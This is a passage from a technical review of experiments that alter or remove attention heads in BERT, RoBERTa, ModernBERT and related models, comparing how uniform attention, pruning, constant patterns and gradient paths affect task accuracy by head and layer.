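| MiniLM | 0.92 |
| MonoBERT-base | 0.73 |
| MonoBERT-large | 0.14 |

In MiniLM, the predicted relevance rose with the weight. In MonoBERT-base it did not rise steadily, even though the correlation was fairly high, and in MonoBERT-large there was almost no linear relation. These correlations measure only how closely each curve follows a straight line, so they don't show how much the prediction changed.

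In an intact model, a weight near 1 means that [CLS] attends to little else. Vast and colleagues therefore suggest that MiniLM predicts relevance unless it detects signs that a document is irrelevant. A version they trained with harder irrelevant documents predicted "relevant" whatever the weight was, which they interpret as a stronger form of the same strategy. Attention patterns offer some further support, since a few MiniLM heads attend more strongly between query and document when the document is irrelevant, on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets. MonoBERT-base shows this pattern only in part, and MonoBERT-large doesn't seem to show it at all.

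This claim rests on only one query-document pair, though a second pair would probably have given the same curves. With all other weights at zero, nothing from the query or the document can reach [CLS], so the output depends only on the model and the chosen weight. The experiment shows how MiniLM's later computations respond to this weight, but not how the weight varies between real documents. To find that out, researchers would have to record the weight in each head for many relevant and irrelevant documents, then swap the recorded values between documents while leaving the rest of the attention unchanged.

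## Which layers and heads depend on their attention weights

Most of the experiments described so far changed the attention to one token or between two groups of tokens. Other studies replace a head's whole attention pattern, or every pattern in a layer. Some keep the value vectors, so the head still adds something to each token, while others remove the head's output. Some also retrain part of the model afterwards so it can adapt to the change.

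### Uniform attention in one head or layer

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT-base on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. They then set every attention weight in a head to 1/L, where L is the number of tokens. The head's output becomes the plain average of the value vectors, the same for every token:

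o_i = (1/L) Σ_j v_j

This removes the head's attention pattern but not the head, which now adds an average of the text to every token.

On every task, disabling some heads improved the score. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 percentage points on the sentence-similarity task STS-B to 1.2 on MRPC. On MRPC and RTE, disabling a random head raised the score on average. Making attention uniform throughout the first layer raised the RTE score by 3.2 points, but the same kind of change lowered scores on MNLI and the question-answering task QNLI by up to 0.2 points.

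The largest gains come from small datasets. RTE has about 2,700 text pairs and MRPC 5,800, compared with 440,000 for MNLI. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, left RTE and MRPC out of their BERT experiments because results on them tend to be noisy. The best of 144 small changes would probably be positive even if none of them had a real effect.

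Kovaleva and colleagues also found two heads, in layers 2 and 4, that mattered for both STS-B and RTE. These heads gave high weights to words that occurred in both sentences of a pair. Two other heads seemed to link verbs to their participants, such as "sell" to the buyer, but disabling either one did not reduce accuracy on any task.

### When uniform attention does more harm than removal

Making attention uniform in a head that mostly attends to [SEP] may be a larger change than removing the head. If the head normally adds almost nothing, removing it changes little, but uniform attention makes it add an average of the whole text.

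Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, tried both changes on the same heads. Their model was BERT-large (24 layers of 16 heads), fine-tuned to find answers in SQuAD passages. They sorted the heads into four types by how much they attended to special tokens and punctuation, and by how distant the other attended tokens were. Then they changed all heads of one type at once, without retraining. The unedited model was 82.9% accurate.

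| Where the heads attend | Share of heads | Mainly in | Accuracy, heads removed | Accuracy, uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely across the text | 26% | Early layers | 79.9% | 74.7% |
| Nearby tokens | 26% | Almost all layers | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Widely, and to special tokens | 34% | Middle layers | 73.3% | 9.1% |
| Special tokens and punctuation | 13% | Late layers | 81.4% | 53.2% |

Uniform attention did more damage than removal for all four types of head. For the heads that attend mostly to special tokens and punctuation, removal lowered performance by 1.4 points and uniform attention lowered it by 29.7. The attention patterns of these heads matter because they keep the heads from adding something harmful, so Guan and colleagues' label for them, "insignificant", describes only what the heads contribute.

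Of the BERT experiments described here, this one comes closest to the masking test of the no-op hypothesis. It counts against the idea that attention to special tokens doesn't matter. But uniform attention changes more than masking [SEP] does, because it also removes the differences among the head's weights on the other tokens. Some of these heads may also attend mainly to [CLS] or punctuation rather than [SEP].

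The same study shows which heads carry information between the question and the passage. Accuracy was 75.5% when only the heads in the third row could attend across the two segments, and 10.1% when only the heads that attend to nearby tokens could.

### A gradient score for whole heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed whole heads from BERT-base after fine-tuning it on MNLI. They multiplied each head's output by a gate ξ_h, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the head is removed. The attention layer's output for token i is then:

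Σ_h ξ_h W_h o_i^h

Raising one gate by a small amount ε adds ε o_i to that head's output for every token. This changes the loss by ε Σ_i g_i · o_i, so, leaving out the head index on the right:

∂L/∂ξ_h = Σ_i g_i · o_i = Σ_i Σ_j a_ij g_i · v_j

The gradient for the gate is therefore the sum of weight times gradient over all the attention weights in the head. Michel and colleagues take its absolute value for each example and average over the data:

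I_h = average of |∂L/∂ξ_h|

As with single weights, taking the absolute value keeps examples with opposite effects from cancelling out. But weights with opposite effects within one example still cancel, so a head with a low score may still contain important weights.

Michel and colleagues found that removing a single head usually had little effect on accuracy. They also removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. The largest losses were 0.96 points in layer 9 and 0.72 in layer 8, and no loss was statistically significant at the 1% level. But they could not remove as many heads from every layer at once without losing accuracy. When they removed heads from the whole model, starting with the lowest scores, accuracy on MNLI held up until about 40% of the heads were gone and then fell sharply. The drop began at about 50% on CoLA and MRPC and 60% on SST-2.

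Michel and colleagues compared two orders of pruning, and ranking heads by the gradient score worked better than ranking them by how much accuracy the model lost without each one. Hao and colleagues later found the same. This is surprising if the score is only a quick estimate of that loss. One possible reason is that accuracy changes only when an answer changes, while the gradient also responds to changes in confidence. Michel and colleagues did not report how closely the score matched the measured effect of removing each head, and in the small decoders that Ye tested, gradient size only partly predicted that effect.

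The choice of important heads was also unstable. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) applied the score to BERT-base on nine GLUE tasks, with five random initialisations of the classifier per task. They pruned heads and feed-forward networks as long as the model kept 90% of its performance. Agreement between initialisations on which heads were kept was only 0.15 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Most heads had similarly low scores, so small differences determined which were pruned first.

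On QNLI, the surviving heads were mostly in the early and middle layers. This is weak evidence about which layers matter most, because both studies rescale the scores so that their squares sum to one within each layer. Twelve equally important heads would each score 0.29, however much their layer mattered. If one head dominated a layer, it would score almost 1 and the others almost 0, so pruning would remove the others early. The locations of the surviving heads therefore partly reflect how evenly importance is spread within each layer.

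### Do important heads resist pruning?

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out that a head's importance depends on whether the other heads stay fixed or can adapt. Michel and colleagues kept the other heads fixed, while Budhraja and colleagues let them adapt by fine-tuning BERT-base for ten epochs after removing heads. Removing a random half of the heads lowered accuracy on four GLUE tasks by an average of 0.9 points, and removing 90% lowered it by 7.0.

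"On the Weak Link between Importance and Prunability of Attention Heads" concludes that a head's importance is only weakly related to whether it can be pruned. The most direct test used a translation model, not BERT, and found that keeping the heads in positions earlier work had judged important was not consistently better than removing them. The BERT test compared whole layers and found no consistent difference between removing heads from the first layers and removing them from the last.

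Prasanna and colleagues tested the gradient score more directly in BERT. After retraining, randomly chosen sets of heads and feed-forward networks mostly performed about as well as sets of the same size chosen by the score. A high score can therefore show that a fine-tuned model uses a head, but not that a retrained model would need it.

The middle layers seemed to be an exception. In 14 of 16 comparisons, Budhraja and colleagues found that removing the heads of middle layers hurt performance more than removing the heads of the same number of layers split between the top and bottom. On QNLI, removing the heads of four middle layers lowered the score by 5.5 points, compared with 1.2 points for the top two and bottom two layers.

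However, the middle layers are also adjacent, and removing adjacent layers does more damage than removing alternate ones. Comparing blocks of consecutive layers avoids this problem. Removing the heads from the middle eight layers left average accuracy at 85.2%, compared with 85.1% for the top eight and 85.0% for the bottom eight. With blocks of six, removing the middle block lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 points more than removing the top or bottom block, mostly because of SST-2. Much of the middle layers' apparent importance may therefore come from removing adjacent layers.

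### Constant attention patterns

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced a head's attention weights with their average over many texts. Unlike uniform attention, the average preserves any tendency to attend to particular positions, such as the previous token. It also preserves attention to [SEP], because the researchers moved that token to a fixed position. Heads that normally add little can therefore continue to do so.

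The researchers tested the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on MNLI, SST-2, MRPC, CoLA, named entity recognition and part-of-speech tagging. Replacing every head's attention matrix with that head's average pattern lowered performance by 8% on average, relative to the original score. Replacing half of the matrices usually made little difference and sometimes improved the score slightly. To choose which half, the researchers learned a mixing weight between each head's own pattern and its average. On MNLI, this worked better than choosing heads at random or by layer order, starting from either the first or the last layer.

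The 8% figure may understate the damage, because Hassid and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on the vectors from every layer, which could compensate for some of it. Their results for RoBERTa-base with all attention weights set to zero show how much the classifier could compensate, since no token in that version receives anything from another token inside the encoder.

| Task | Original attention | Constant average | No attention | Share of attention's benefit kept |
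|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| MRPC | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| SST-2 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| MNLI | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |
| NER | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| POS | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |

The last column divides the gain from constant attention by the gain from the original attention, both measured against no attention. Constant patterns were almost sufficient for labelling words, where neighbouring words often provide the necessary context. On MNLI, which requires comparing two texts, they kept only a quarter of the benefit. The overall drop of 8% doesn't show this difference because the classifier did fairly well on several tasks even without attention.

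The models with the highest original scores also had the largest drops, which Hassid and colleagues take as a sign that better models make better use of attention. Their results are for pretrained encoders, and they acknowledge that fine-tuned ones may behave differently.

*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) avoids the new classifier by testing the decoder Qwen3-4B without further training. The loss in accuracy depended greatly on which heads the researchers replaced. When they chose heads whose attention varied little, accuracy on SST-2 fell by at most 3.2 points at any replacement rate they tried. With another selection rule, it fell by about 25.6 points when they replaced 20% of the heads. The largest loss came with a strong shift towards predicting one label, an error that a newly trained classifier could probably correct.

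### Paths through attention and skip connections

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, used gradients to trace how information gets from a word to the prediction. By the chain rule, the gradient of the output with respect to a word's embedding is a sum over all paths between them, where each path contributes the product of the gradients along its steps. They averaged these products over inputs on the line from the mask token's embedding to the word's actual embedding.

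There are too many paths to check individually, so Lu and colleagues first selected the most influential token position in each layer, then the most influential attention head or skip connection between each selected position and the next. A skip connection, or residual connection, carries a token's vector past the attention heads unchanged.

The experiments used a six-layer BERT for verb and pronoun agreement and BERT-base for sentiment. Skip connections made up 75.4% of the steps on the selected paths, about three times as many as attention heads. This percentage counts steps, not how much influence they carried. The selected paths together carried 14% to 21% of the positive influence in the agreement tasks and about 1% in the sentiment task.

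Such a high share of skip connections is also expected from the architecture, because information needs attention only when it moves to another token. If it moves once in six layers, five of the six steps, or 83%, are skip connections. In one agreement example, information about the subject stayed at the subject's position until a head in the last layer moved it to the masked verb, so the path depended on that one attention step.

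To compare these paths with ones that follow the largest attention weights, Lu and colleagues kept only the token vectors on each set of paths and set the others to zero. Accuracy was 96% to 100% with the gradient paths and 47% to 65% with the attention paths, which did hardly better than random paths. But this comparison exaggerates the advantage of gradients, because the search for gradient paths used the correct answer and favoured paths that supported it. On pronoun agreement, the model was 98% to 99% accurate with only the gradient paths, but 73% to 83% accurate when intact.

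### Newer models and a comparison by layer

Tests on Laya, the ModernBERT classifier discussed earlier, show that the type of intervention can change which layers look important. *Deneb-Vritra* reports that blocking the option markers' attention to the names in layer 16 alone reduced the rate of following the name by 41.2 points. Replacing the outputs of all heads in one layer with their averages had its largest effect, 12.2 points, in layer 12 and reduced the rate by less than 5 points in layer 16. The effect in layer 16 was probably smaller because the replacement also removed attention to the descriptions, which normally works against following the name.

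*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) made attention between rows uniform in one layer at a time of TabICLv2, a transformer for tables. This lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 points for the first layer and 0.2 for the last.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tested Geneformer, a BERT-type encoder for gene data. Neither removing all heads in layer 14 nor removing the feed-forward networks from three layers changed the score. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, but the score may also be insensitive to such changes.

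The table compares the findings by layer. BERT layers count from 1, and those of Laya and TabICLv2 from 0.

| Study | Model | Change | Most affected | Least affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | BERT-base | Uniform attention in one layer | Layer 1 on RTE, where the score rose | Varies by task |
| Michel and colleagues | BERT-base | Keep one head in a layer | 9 and 8, not significant | 1, 7 and 10 |
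| Prasanna and colleagues | BERT-base, QNLI | Prune by gradient score | Early and middle | Late |
| Budhraja and colleagues | BERT-base, retrained | Remove heads of several layers | Middle and neighbouring layers | Alternate or split layers |
| Guan and colleagues | BERT-large | Uniform attention by head type | Local heads in almost all layers; mixed heads in the middle | Widely attending heads in early layers |
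| *Deneb-Vritra* | ModernBERT-large | Block attention to names | 16, then 13, 17 and 20 | Most others |
| *Deneb-Vritra* | ModernBERT-large | Average all head outputs in a layer | 12, then 0, 2, 10, 11 and 15 | Most others |
| *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* | TabICLv2 | Uniform attention in one or two layers | First two | 6 and 7 |

In BERT, changing a single layer usually had little effect. Several studies suggest that the middle layers matter more, but the losses Michel and colleagues measured there were not significant, and those in Budhraja and colleagues' experiments were partly due to removing adjacent layers. Gradients for attention to [SEP] are small from layer 5 on, but the middle layers could still matter because their heads also attend to words.

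Results for the last layers vary most with the intervention. Document rankers fail when [CLS] can't attend to anything in those layers, yet the MNLI score fell by only 0.12 points when Michel and colleagues kept a single head in layer 12. One head may be enough to bring [CLS] the information it needs, while blocking [CLS] in every head prevents it from getting any. When Budhraja and colleagues removed all the heads in the last layer, the MNLI score fell by only 0.7 points, because the model could learn during fine-tuning to move that information to [CLS] in earlier layers.
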